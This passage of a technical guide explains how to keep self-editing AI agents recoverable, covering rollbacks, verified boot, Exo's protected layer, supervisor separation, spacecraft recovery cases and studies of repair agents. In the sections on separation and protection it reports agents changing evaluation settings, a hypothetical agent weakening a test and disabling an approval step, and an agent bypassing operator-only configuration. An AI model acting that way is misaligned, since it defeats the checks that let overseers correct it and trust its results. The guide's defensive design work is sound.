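VentureBeat (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints from users. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on standard tests were generally good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the good test and trial results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

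The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses those same ratings to judge models in its trials. A model trained to please people in the moment will probably pass a test that measures whether people were pleased. An agent that trains on its own task scores has the same problem, so the health check should include some measures not used in training.

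OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. These included the ratings and changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Testing each change separately would not have revealed a combined effect.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems with a model's general behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good.
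- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before each release.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain updates early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had the old version ready, but switching a very large service back to it still took a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Changing the model's instructions was much faster and reduced the harm in the meantime. An agent's operator could likewise prepare restricted instructions to use while a large checkpoint loads, such as allowing the agent to answer questions but not send messages.

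### When the provider controls the weights

OpenAI could undo its update because it had both versions. A customer who rents a model can only send requests to whatever version the provider is running.

A hosted model can change without the customer doing anything. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name in about a year. It didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. The operator of an agent that depends on such a model may spend days looking for a fault in a harness that nobody has changed.

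Comparing the latest harness with an old version, as suggested earlier for provider outages, can show whether a drop in performance comes from the harness or from the model. The operator runs the same tasks on both versions every day. If both do worse on the same day, the model or another outside service has probably changed, and rolling back the harness won't help. The operator has to save the scores and some of the answers as they come in, because once the provider replaces the model, nobody outside the provider can run the old one.

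Some providers let customers request a fixed version of a model. Zweiger and colleagues, for example, graded their model's answers with a version of GPT-4.1 whose full name included the date 2025-04-14. Anyone who builds an agent on a rented model should use a fixed version if there is one, and record its full name with each version of the harness. A fixed version protects against unannounced changes, but only while the provider keeps offering it.

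A rollback target can become unusable when a provider retires the model it was tested with. Suppose an agent's baseline is version 40 of its harness, tested with model A. In March, the provider retires model A and the operator switches the live agent to model B. In June, an edit breaks the agent, and the supervisor restores version 40. The restored settings still specify model A, so every call fails. The operator can change the name to model B, but version 40's prompts may suit model A better, and model B may require tool requests in a different format. Nobody has tested this combination, so the operator has no version known to work, despite having saved every file correctly.

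A model change is much easier to handle while the old model is still available. The operator can run the baseline's tests on both models, fix whatever breaks, and record the old harness with the new model as a new baseline. Technology leaders interviewed in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) also recommend retesting agents whenever their models change. A supervisor can also check daily that each saved version's model still responds, and remove the last-known-good label from any version whose model is no longer available.

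An operator who wants a fallback that no provider can withdraw needs a downloaded copy of an open-weights model and a machine that can run it. The harness has to work with both this model and the rented one. The fallback model can be weaker, because it only has to keep the most important jobs going, or help fix the agent, until the operator has tested a replacement. The operator should switch the agent to it now and then and give it some real tasks, since a copy that has never been run may not work when it is needed.

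## Keeping the recovery mechanism outside the agent's control

The first OpenClaw case showed that a leftover part of a broken system can undo a repair, so the saved version and the program that restores it both need protection. Device makers put a small amount of code where updates can't change it, and that code checks the rest of the software before running it.

### Boot code that updates can't change

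An Android phone typically starts from code in read-only memory. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* explains how this code and the programs it loads use digital signatures to check the rest of the system. The phone's maker computes a signature from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the maker and hasn't changed, but can't sign a different file.

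The bootloader uses the maker's public key to check a short signed list of hashes covering each part of the operating system. It then hashes a part and compares the result with the list, so one signature can protect several gigabytes. Hashing a large partition at every start would take too long, so Android checks it in pieces as it reads them. If a piece doesn't match, Android doesn't use the data and enters an error state, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*.

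The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has guidelines that apply the same idea to all the built-in software in a computer, including that of disks and network cards. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, set out the draft, and NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final version. The guidelines have three principles:

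- Protection: prevent unauthorised changes to code and important settings.
- Detection: notice when code or settings have become corrupted.
- Recovery: restore them to a sound state.

Each depends on a root of trust, a component the device has to trust because nothing else could detect its misbehaviour. A root of trust must either be unchangeable or accept only verified updates, and the operating system must not be able to interfere with it.

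Several of the draft's detailed rules apply almost directly to agents. The backup copy should be protected separately from the running version. A device also must not use its stored settings to decide how to repair them. If an agent's configuration file contains the line "on failure, restore version 40" and a bad edit corrupts the file, the supervisor may restore the wrong version or none at all. Regenscheid suggests building a fixed restore order into the code, such as the last-known-good copy, an earlier copy, a remote copy, and finally factory defaults. Recovery should also preserve the faulty version where practical, because overwriting it destroys evidence of what went wrong.

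The guidelines distinguish the origin of an update from permission to install it. The maker's signature establishes the origin, while permission usually comes from the device's owner. Agent software from a developer can follow the same pattern. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, its releases carry signed records of their origin.

When an agent edits itself, there is no outside vendor to sign the new version. An operator could instead use a guardian, a component outside the agent's control that decides whether to activate a proposed version. The guardian would test each version and sign the hash of any that passed, and the launcher would start only signed versions. The signing key has to stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could approve its own edits. A valid signature would confirm that the guardian accepted that exact version, but the version could still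 have faults that the tests missed.

### When security rules out the old version

A signature stays valid after someone finds a security hole in the software. An attacker could therefore install an old version that the maker really did sign, and then use the hole. To prevent this, Android includes one or more rollback numbers in the signed data and keeps a record of the lowest numbers it will accept. The phone starts a system only if

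rollback number ≥ stored number

for every pair. Suppose slot A has the numbers 42 and 101, and slot B has 43 and 103. While the stored numbers are 42 and 101, the phone can start from either slot. Once it raises them to 43 and 103, it refuses slot A. The system in A is still complete and correctly signed, but it no longer works as a spare.

Google's Pixel 10 phones had this problem in May 2026. Droid Life (2026) quotes Google's warning that the month's update stops four Pixel 10 models from starting older builds of Android 16. The update raised the minimum bootloader version, but the phone's inactive slot still held an older bootloader. According to Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices*, if the owner manually installs a build that fails to start in the active slot, the phone falls back to the inactive slot, rejects the old bootloader there, and can't start.

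Ordinary updates carry less risk because they replace the old bootloader in the inactive slot. Google recommends that people who install builds by hand start the May version successfully, install the same version again through the normal update process, and restart. Both slots then hold a version that the phone accepts.

Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reports complaints that some failures leave a Pixel unusable unless it is restored with tools that only Google has. Blocking old versions protects most owners from a real attack, but a maker that stops owners from going back to an old version should give them another way to recover.

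The NIST draft allows devices to return to an older version with proper authorisation, for example from someone who is physically present. Pressing a button on the device can count, but a command typed into a remote console can't, because malicious software might imitate it. An agent's operator should be equally wary of approval by chat message if the agent's own harness handles the chat.

OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) records a flaw, now patched, that let an agent change configuration settings reserved for the operator. A supervisor that restores a version from before such a patch also restores the flaw. Archives of old agents have a similar problem. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an old version's saved score may predate stricter safety rules, so the system can keep choosing an unsafe version until someone tests it again.

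An operator can set a minimum version to keep the supervisor from restoring older code with security holes, but should first make sure that at least two working versions meet that minimum. If every acceptable version fails, the supervisor could start an older one without network access or chat accounts, only to help with the repair. This keeps the old code available without exposing its security holes to outsiders.

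### Updating the recovery code

Read-only recovery code is safe from bad updates, but nobody can fix its bugs, so most operators will want to change at least part of it. Regenscheid requires that update code keep working while it is being replaced, or be recoverable at the next restart, even if the power fails halfway through writing.

Two copies make this possible if the operator replaces them in the right order:

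1. Leave the old recovery program in charge and write the new one somewhere else.
2. Check the new copy's hash or signature.
3. Start the new program on trial, with the old one ready to take over.
4. Give the new program a deliberately broken test agent and confirm that it restores a working version.
5. Only then overwrite the old program.

At every step, at least one complete copy has passed its tests. Google's instructions for the Pixel 10 follow the same order. The owner starts the new version successfully before replacing the old one in the other slot.

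The fourth step is easy to skip because a new supervisor can look healthy without it. It might launch the agent correctly for months while a bug in its restore routine goes unnoticed. Normal launches don't use that routine, so only a rehearsed failure tests it before the operator needs it in an emergency.

Some code still has to choose between the two recovery programs, as with the two copies of a bootloader described earlier. This selector can be very short because it only reads a record, counts failed attempts and starts one of the two programs. An operator should therefore rarely need to change it.

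It is also best not to update the supervisor and the agent at the same time. If the agent then fails, the operator can't easily tell which update caused the failure, and the new supervisor may not be able to read the old one's list of good versions. If an operator replaces the only signing key with a wrong one, the launcher will reject every later version, including the one meant to fix the mistake. The operator can avoid this by adding the new key and confirming that the launcher accepts a version signed with it before removing the old key.

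### Exo's two layers

Exo is the most complete published attempt to build this kind of protection into a self-editing agent. Krentsel and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the software company Braintrust, divide the harness into two layers:

| Layer | What it contains | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Editable (the executor) | Prompts, tools, memory retrieval, connections to outside services, scheduling, and the agent's strategy for improving itself | The agent edits the code and asks to activate it |
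| Protected | The history, a store of saved files, credentials, the interface to the agent's workspace, and the guardian | The developers change it |

The division is like the one between an operating system's kernel, which controls the hardware, and the programs that run on top. The protected layer is meant to decide as little as possible, but it need not be small. Exo's core has about 20,000 lines of code, while the executor an agent starts with has about 1,000.

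Suppose an agent needs a better tool for reading error logs. The executor's source code appears as ordinary files in the agent's sandbox, an isolated workspace where it runs commands. The agent edits these files with its usual tools while the old executor keeps running, then asks the guardian to activate the new code. The guardian builds the code and, if the build succeeds, switches to the new executor. The agent continues the same task with its history and workspace intact.

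In Krentsel and colleagues' notation, πₜ is the executor in use at step t, π′ is the proposed replacement, and sₜ is the state of the whole system. The guardian G returns 1 if it accepts the proposal and 0 if it doesn't. The replacement rule is:

- πₜ₊₁ = π′ if G(sₜ, π′) = 1
- πₜ₊₁ = πₜ otherwise

A rejected edit therefore leaves the old executor running.

The history is append-only, so the agent can add records to the end but can't change or delete existing ones. It includes messages, tool calls, their results and every replacement of the executor. Memory and other saved files can change, but the store keeps their earlier versions.

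Exo can restore the executor, the stored data and the workspace separately. If an operator returns to yesterday's executor, today's history is still there, so the agent can read what it tried and why it failed. Restoring a full backup would erase that record along with the faulty code.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a related design in which an agent's rules are part of its log. An operator can copy a run as it stood just before a change, apply the change to the copy, and compare the two results without repeating the earlier steps. The paper doesn't test this with an agent that improves itself.

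### The proof and its assumptions

Krentsel and colleagues prove that no series of edits can erase Exo's history, given three assumptions:

1. The history is intact at the start.
2. Every operation that affects protected data goes through the protected layer.
3. Every operation that the protected layer allows leaves the existing records unchanged.

The proof uses induction. Suppose the history is intact after some number of steps. By the second assumption, the next operation can affect the history only through the protected layer, and by the third, that layer leaves the old records unchanged, so the history is still intact one step later. Since it was intact at the start, it remains intact after any finite number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on what the executor does, so it covers both careless and malicious edits.

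The same reasoning applies to the executors. If the first executor has some property, and the guardian accepts only replacements that also have it, every executor has that property when the guardian installs it. Exo's default guardian checks one such property, that the code builds.

Checking each update separately works for any fixed standard, such as a maximum set of permissions. It also works for Shah and Kathrotia's rule that an edited harness must never have broader access than its parent, because if no single edit can widen access, a series of edits can't either. It fails for a rule that only limits how much worse each version may be than the last, because small losses add up.

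The proof is sound, but it is short because it assumes most of what it needs. The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If the agent can write directly to the disk where Exo stores the history, or an administrator can delete records freely, the guarantee no longer holds. Exo's development setup uses the two-layer design but leaves much of the system writable. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that this setup doesn't enforce the boundary, so people who try Exo this way don't get the protection.

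Preserving the history doesn't keep the agent running either. If an edit changes the model's name to one that doesn't exist, the code still builds, so the default guardian activates it. The new executor can't call the model, so the agent can't write a repair or request the old version. Under the replacement rule, the faulty executor stays in place until something else requests a change. A hung executor also stays in place until a separate authority stops it.

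An Exo operator would therefore need to add an outside supervisor like the one in MOSS. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stronger guardians that could run a candidate in a copy of its environment, have a model inspect it, or require a person's approval. The agent could propose new tests, but someone else would have to authorise any change to the acceptance rules.

A restored workspace may also be incomplete. If Exo uses Docker, a common program for running containers, a snapshot leaves out the memory of running processes and any source code stored on the host computer and shared with the container. The operator has to save those separately.

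### What the Exo experiments measured

The published experiments tested whether self-editing makes an agent cheaper and more successful. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks involving apps, Exo completed 96.9% of the test tasks both with and without self-editing. Its model costs were $0.141 per task with self-editing and $0.359 without it. In an open-world game based on RuneScape, training a character's combat skills cost $3.71 with Exo, compared with $7.26 and $7.95 with two other coding agents, Codex and Pi.

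Self-editing didn't always save money. When the agents had to complete many different quests, with little repeated work, Exo spent $0.28 per quest point and the other two spent $0.24 and $0.21. The benefit also depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini, an older and weaker model, the agent made few edits and didn't reuse its new tools on the test tasks.

None of these experiments tested whether Exo would recover from a deliberately broken executor. In the combat run, the agent edited itself 16 times and still reached its goal, which is evidence that self-editing can work for hours without a fatal mistake. Krentsel and colleagues also report that Exo has handled around 10,000 tasks in real use, but give no count of rejected updates, rollbacks or agents that stopped working. They describe Exo as early software in a May 2026 copy of the project's documentation.

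Researchers could test this directly with relatively few resources. They could give the agent edits that cause each of the four failures described at the start, repeat each edit many times, and count how often the agent resumes work without human help. The default guardian would probably catch broken syntax but miss most of the other failures.

### Three levels of separation

An operator can tell an agent not to touch its recovery system, run that system as a separate process, or put it under a separate account or on another machine. These offer very different protection:

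| Boundary | Accidents it stops | Accidents it misses | Deliberate acts it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt | Edits that the model recognises as forbidden | A script that changes the wrong folder; a rule that is no longer in the model's input | None reliably |
| A separate process on the same machine, under the same account | Crashes, hangs and bad edits that affect only the agent's own program | A clean-up script that deletes the supervisor's files; a full disk | Some, if the agent's tools can't run commands or reach the supervisor's files |
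| A separate account or machine | Damage to the supervisor's files by any program running with the agent's permissions | A faulty version that passes the tests; a mistake by an administrator | Changes to the tests, saved versions or logs, provided the agent has no administrator rights or login for the supervisor |

A rule in the prompt is worth having because it is easy to add and prevents some mistakes. But it works only if the agent remembers it, recognises that it applies, and follows it. If an edit damages the part of the harness that builds the prompt, the rule may disappear just when the operator needs it.

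A separate process keeps running when the agent crashes, which is enough for most of the watchdogs and supervisors described earlier. But it protects files much less, because on most computers two programs running under the same account can change the same files. Each can also stop the other. *Parallax* (2026) describes a separate process that checks an agent's actions and has its settings built into compiled code, so the agent can't loosen the checks by editing a settings file. However, an agent that can run any command under the same account may still be able to replace the whole program.

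A check also achieves little if the agent can bypass it, as the OpenClaw agent did with its configuration tool. *AgentKernel* (2026) distinguishes safeguards that are optional for an agent's software from a layer that controls all of the software's access to models, tools and storage. Exo's proof requires such a layer.

A separate account is a much stronger boundary because the operating system enforces it. On a Linux machine, the operator can run the agent under an account without administrator rights and let a different account own the supervisor, the saved versions, the tests and the record of which version to start. The agent puts a proposed version in a shared folder. The supervisor copies it to a private folder, then tests and starts that copy, so the agent can't change the files between the test and the start.

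A separate machine also protects the saved versions from disk failures, operating system crashes and an agent that uses up all the memory. But the supervisor then needs a network connection and a login to the agent's machine. A lost connection can look like a crashed agent, so the supervisor should check the connection before it restores anything. For one person's assistant, a separate account on the same computer is probably enough, as long as the good versions are regularly copied elsewhere.

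Deliberate interference is already a practical concern. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that agents at the company changed evaluation settings in July 2026. An operator whose agent can run commands should therefore keep the tests under a different account from the start, which takes little extra work and also prevents accidents.

### How much to protect

Researchers disagree about how much of a harness belongs in the protected layer. Krentsel and colleagues want to protect only what safe self-editing requires. They expect models to keep improving and believe a harness designed by people will hold back a model that could design a better one.

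Their experiments give this view some support. On AppWorld, the agent rearranged its own prompts so that more of the text stayed the same from one call to the next. This raised the share of input that the provider could reuse from its cache, at a lower price, from 57.5% to 86.1%. The agent couldn't have made this change if the protected layer had included the code that builds prompts.

A small core is also easier to check and needs fewer updates, each of which could break the recovery system. Harness code is often poorly tested. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of open-source agents in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in the code that handles model output. If all the harness code were in the protected layer, the agent could not fix the bugs in it.

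The case for a larger core is that an agent can do harm without touching the history or the guardian. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, lets a new tool write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. If all three controls are in the editable layer, each edit could pass a guardian that checks only whether the code builds. Exo's documentation from May 2026 does list approvals among the executor's functions.

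Several other designs therefore put more outside the agent's control. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends letting an agent propose new skills but not change security tests or expand its permissions, and having someone independent approve important updates. In *RegenHarness* (2026), which concerns robots, the system can revise its task templates and some recovery policies, but not its acceptance test or the safety mechanisms beneath it.

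The gate built by Tayebati and colleagues is at the far end of this range, since the agent can change only its written rules. Those rules are easy to read and remove, but an agent limited to them can't fix a bug in a tool or write a faster one. Its gains in task scores were mostly small, and they aren't directly comparable with Exo's cost savings because the two studies measured different things with different models.

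*L3M* (2026) lets an agent write new tools within strict limits. The agent writes each tool in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and can use it after the next restart. Before loading a tool, the harness checks that the code uses only approved building blocks, has the right form, and can affect only permitted kinds of things. The agent can therefore gain new abilities without granting itself new permissions. The paper argues for this confinement and tests it, but doesn't prove it. The agent also has to write in a restrictive language, so existing Python or JavaScript code would need rewriting.

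Exo's experiments compare an editable harness with a fixed one, so they can't show how large the protected layer should be. For recovery, it is reasonable to protect any component that helps decide which version runs. These components include the saved versions, the acceptance tests, the launcher, the permissions and the log. An agent can experiment with prompts, ordinary tools and memory retrieval, which don't affect that decision, as long as the supervisor can restore the old ones.

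By that standard, Exo's core lacks a protected connection to the owner. Connections to chat services are part of the executor, which the agent can edit, so an edit could cut off the owner while the code still builds and the agent keeps working. The guardian should accept a rollback command from the owner through a connection that the agent can't edit.

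## Repair when no working version can be restored

A rollback needs an old version that still works, and sometimes there isn't one. A new version may have converted the database to a format that the old code can't read, the provider may have retired the model that every saved version calls, or the disk that held the copies may have failed. Someone or something then has to repair or rebuild the agent.

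An operator has four last resorts:

- A safe mode starts the installed software with as few parts as possible, so that someone can inspect and fix the rest. For an agent, this could mean built-in settings, an empty temporary memory, and no plugins or scheduled jobs.
- A recovery image is a complete copy of a working system that replaces whatever is installed. The operator then restores the agent's memory and settings separately.
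- An out-of-band channel is a way to reach and control a system that does not depend on the software being updated. Many companies that rent out servers provide one as a console on their website.
- A person with physical access can press the power button, attach a disk or type at the keyboard.

### Phone recovery modes and Quick Machine Recovery

A phone's recovery mode is a small system that can start when the main one can't. Its main remedy is a factory reset, which didn't reliably help in the phone failures described earlier.

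Windows has a similar small system, the Windows Recovery Environment, and Microsoft has added a way for it to download repairs. Microsoft built this feature, Quick Machine Recovery, for large outages that would otherwise need someone to visit each computer, as the CrowdStrike outage did. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* describes the steps:

1. After several failed starts, the computer enters the recovery environment.
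2. It connects to the internet by cable or Wi-Fi.
3. It searches Windows Update for a fix for a known, widespread startup fault.
4. If it finds one, it installs the fix and restarts. Otherwise, the owner can still use the older recovery tools.

Windows Quick Machine Recovery can help only after Microsoft finds the cause of the failure and publishes a fix. Miller (2025) points out in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages* that the feature doesn't return the computer to an earlier state in the meantime.

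The feature is now in general use and requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later. It is on by default in Windows Home, but a company's IT department has to enable it on the computers it manages, according to the forum guide *Enable or Disable Quick Machine Recovery in Windows 11*. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* states that the feature supports only wired networks and Wi-Fi with a WPA or WPA2 password, so a laptop that joins its office Wi-Fi with a company certificate would need a cable.

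If no fix is available, the owner can return the whole system drive to an earlier restore point. This also reverts files, apps and passwords, and Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows* warns that later changes are lost. If the drive is encrypted with BitLocker, the owner needs the recovery key. Another option is Cloud Rebuild, which gets a recovery image over the network. *Windows 11 Adds Cloud Rebuild To Rescue Bricked Computers* (Harper, 2026) reports that Microsoft began offering it in a preview update in November.

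No vendor will publish a fix for a fault that an agent wrote into its own harness, because the fault exists on only one machine. The operator can still deliver a fix the way vendors do. After several failed starts, the agent's supervisor could check a fixed web address for a signed repair script, which the operator could publish from a phone. The operator should also keep the key to any encrypted backup outside the agent's own password store.

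### Spirit's restart loop

NASA's Spirit rover landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and began restarting repeatedly on its 18th Martian day. Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* explains how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) stopped the restarts.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory. At each start, the computer built a list of these files in its working memory. A design flaw kept space in the list for deleted files, and a wrong setting let the list grow until it used all the free memory. The next program that tried to create a file froze. A health monitor detected this and restarted the computer, which rebuilt the same list and ran out of memory again.

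The rover had two copies of its flight software and switched between them each time it restarted. This didn't help because both copies read the same files. An agent that keeps two versions of its software has the same weakness if both load the same memory database.

The fault also blocked shutdown, because the shutdown routine waited for the file system with no time limit. Spirit stayed on overnight and drained its batteries until a separate circuit cut the power.

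The team regained control on day 21 with a command called "crippled mode", which the rover's hardware handles without the flight software. The command sets a flag. When the software reads this flag at startup, it ignores the flash memory and creates a small, empty file system in working memory. The new file system has the same name as the old one, so all the other programs run unchanged.

The Spirit rover's restart delays gave the team time to send commands. When a fault recurred during startup, the software waited 15 minutes before the first restart, 15 minutes before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. A supervisor that restarts a broken harness every tenth of a second leaves its operator no time to intervene.

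The mark disappeared whenever Spirit lost power, so the engineers had to send the command again each morning. They used the safe mode to investigate, deleted old files, then erased the flash memory and rebuilt the file system. Normal science resumed on day 33. A software update that April made the rover enter the safe mode by itself after repeated restarts. Reeves and Neilson believe that NASA might have lost the mission without this mode.

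An operator also needs a way to find out what is wrong while the main software is down. In 2013, a memory fault disabled one of the two computers on another Mars rover, Curiosity. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, JPL could diagnose the fault only because that computer could send data about its condition without running the flight software. An agent's supervisor should be able to send logs to the operator when the harness won't start.

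### Viking 1's antenna

Viking 1's lander had worked on Mars for more than six years when an update cut off its contact with Earth. By 1982 its batteries were losing capacity, so engineers sent it new charging instructions. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that the instructions overwrote the part of its memory holding the directions for pointing its main antenna. The antenna no longer pointed at Earth.

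One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently wired to the main antenna. Any command to correct the directions therefore had to arrive through the antenna that the error had turned away.

In January 1982 the engineers had given the lander a program that would start a transmission by itself if eight scheduled transmissions passed without a signal from Earth. This would have helped if the last receiver had broken, but not with this failure, because the program relied on the same antenna directions.

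The team used an old simulation to work out where the antenna would point with the wrong numbers in its memory. The antenna would face Earth only by chance, on particular days and at particular times. The team sent commands at high power, hoping enough of the signal would reach the antenna from the side.

The engineers' tools were also out of date. NASA had retired the computers that once sent commands automatically, and staff now loaded up to 24 commands by hand, at about two minutes each. A new recovery plan needed at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, so the engineers adapted other software to send them. They first used it on 1 February 1983, more than two months after losing contact.

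The lander never replied, and the team ended its main effort in March. Nobody knows why the commands failed, but the antenna may have jammed, or a battery safety switch may have turned off the computer. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) mentions a plan to listen for an automatic transmission on 5 May, but NASA records that no later attempt succeeded. NASA also dates the faulty command to 11 November 1982, but Mudgway's more detailed account gives 19 November.

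An update must not remove the channel the owner needs to correct it. That channel may depend on a chat login, a list of permitted senders, a firewall rule or a remote login setting. Before changing any of these, the supervisor can save the old value and start a ten-minute timer. If the owner doesn't confirm through the changed channel before the timer ends, the supervisor restores the old value. A similar timer on Viking, with a protected copy of the old antenna directions, might have turned the antenna back towards Earth.

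The operator should also have a second, independent channel and avoid changing both in one update. Two chat accounts on the same gateway will fail together, as Viking's automatic transmissions and receiver probably did.

### OpenClaw's repair agent

OpenClaw can hand a failed update to an AI agent. If the owner is at a terminal, OpenClaw's triage command opens a separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, and gives it diagnostic information and the record of what failed. OpenClaw can also run its own repair agent when nobody is there.

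The unattended repair can start before or after the new version is activated. If the new version fails a check before activation, the repair agent tries to fix it using a disposable copy of the settings and data, while the old gateway keeps running. If the agent can't make the new version pass, the updater discards that version. After activation, the updater calls the agent only if something blocks the rollback or the rollback fails. The agent then works on the live installation, where a mistake matters more.

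The updater gives the agent up to three attempts at repair, called turns. Each turn is limited to five minutes and 40 tool calls, and the whole repair to ten minutes. The updater runs its own validation check before the first turn and after each one. It stops when the check passes, when the agent reaches a limit, or when a turn brings no improvement. The agent writes a summary of its work, but the updater doesn't treat it as proof of a repair.

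The agent may run health checks and OpenClaw's repair command, but its rules forbid it from changing login credentials, deleting databases, or starting and stopping the gateway. The updater controls activation, restarts and rollback, so a repair agent that makes a mistake can't activate its own changes.

This division is sensible, but the repair loop doesn't save a copy before each turn or undo a turn that made things worse. On a live installation, a supervisor should do both. Also, the check after activation doesn't call a model, so a damaged model key won't trigger a repair.

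A repair agent also needs a model. OpenClaw tries the default model first, then its listed fallbacks, then any models that the owner's other agents can use. If none of them works, it reports this and stops instead of waiting for someone to log in. The more the repairer shares with the broken agent, the more likely this is:

| What the two share | A fault that stops both | An alternative to keep ready |
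|---|---|---|
| Model | A bad fine-tune, or an outage at the provider | A model from another provider, or one on the operator's own machine |
| Credentials | An expired or overwritten key | A separate account with its own key and spending limit |
| Network | A firewall edit that blocks outgoing connections | A local model, or a person at the console |
| Machine | A full or failing disk | A second machine with a recovery image |

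OpenClaw's rules don't let its repair agent replace a broken key, even if the agent can reach a model through another account. That restriction is reasonable, since an agent that can change credentials can lock out its owner, but it means a person has to fix this fault.

### How often repair breaks working code

OpenClaw's external check matters because models often report bugs in code that has none. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measures what happens when a model keeps looking for bugs with no test to end the search.

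They took 20 programming-contest problems and 40 submitted solutions to each, some correct and some not. A model read a program, which the prompt said might or might not contain bugs, and either changed it or reported that it was fine. The model then got the resulting program with no record of earlier changes, for up to 100 rounds. It never saw a test result. The researchers used hidden tests to calculate two rates:

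- The repair rate is the chance that an incorrect program is correct after the next round.
- The damage rate is the chance that a correct program is incorrect after the next round.

The table gives the rates when the models always chose their most likely output:

| Model and type of edit | Damage rate, runs that began with correct programs | Repair rate, runs that began with incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
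| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one small edit per round | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program rewritten | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one small edit per round | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program rewritten | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Some runs never settled on one version. In one run, the model changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, and would have kept alternating forever. Some of these cycles included both correct and incorrect versions, so the result depended on when the loop stopped.

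Both models are small and old, and a repair agent would normally see error messages. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in newer agents. They gave five models 200 real reports of bugs that had already been fixed, and the agents still changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. An unnecessary edit doesn't always break anything, so these figures aren't damage rates. The strongest current models are newer still and may do better.

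When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first, and then either fix it or leave the code alone, GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug first lowered the figure to 47.5%. But the first instruction also made agents too cautious with partly fixed bugs. All of these bugs still needed a repair, yet GPT-5.4 mini edited the code in just 6.4% of cases, down from about 23%.

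A failing test gives the repairer better grounds for deciding. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, took 27 short Python tasks and prepared one wrong and one correct program for each. They gave models different evidence about the program and allowed them to return it unchanged. Each figure below is out of 135 attempts:

| Starting program and evidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
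|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with its own test report | 113 repaired | 120 repaired |
| Wrong, with no evidence | 97 repaired | 126 repaired |
| Correct, with its own test report | 5 broken | 4 broken |
| Correct, with no evidence | 0 broken | 10 broken |
| Correct, with an old report from the wrong program | 12 broken | 34 broken |

With an up-to-date report, both models repaired over 80% of the wrong programs and broke under 4% of the correct ones, though the larger model repaired slightly more programs without a report. The clearest result is the harm from an outdated report. In one task, the program was meant to shift letters by 4 places. Given a correct program and an old report from a version that shifted them by 12, the smaller model changed the shift back to 12 in all five attempts.

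Tests also help in deciding when to stop. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues made a model revise its code three times, even if it was already correct. With up-to-date test reports, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. They also compared stopping rules across 900 such runs. When the model's own judgment was the only stopping rule, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring the program to pass the visible tests reduced this to 2.4%.

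A short calculation shows why a repairer should stop at the first version that passes. If a program is correct with probability q, and the repair and damage rates are α and β, another round changes the chance that it is correct by

(1 − q)α − qβ.

This is negative whenever q is greater than α ÷ (α + β). In the runs where Gemini started with incorrect programs and rewrote them whole, α was 10.1% and β was 7.3%, so another round did more harm than good once a program was more than about 58% likely to be correct. This was the most favourable setting for repair in Wang-Lin and colleagues' main comparison. A version that has just passed a good set of tests is usually far more than 58% likely to be correct.

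These results support OpenClaw's practice of running a fresh check after every turn and stopping when it passes, but they come from short programs. Gao and colleagues also tried 24 real bugs in larger projects, but their agents finished so few repairs that the effect of the safeguards was unclear. A harness is also large and often poorly tested, so a repaired version should pass the same health checks as any other new version before it is labeled last-known-good.

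### Recovery drills

A recovery plan can fail because a password has expired, a backup is incomplete, or the only person who knows the procedure is on holiday. An operator can find such problems in advance by breaking a copy of the agent on purpose:

1. Restore the latest backup to a spare machine, with separate chat accounts and no access to real customers or payments.
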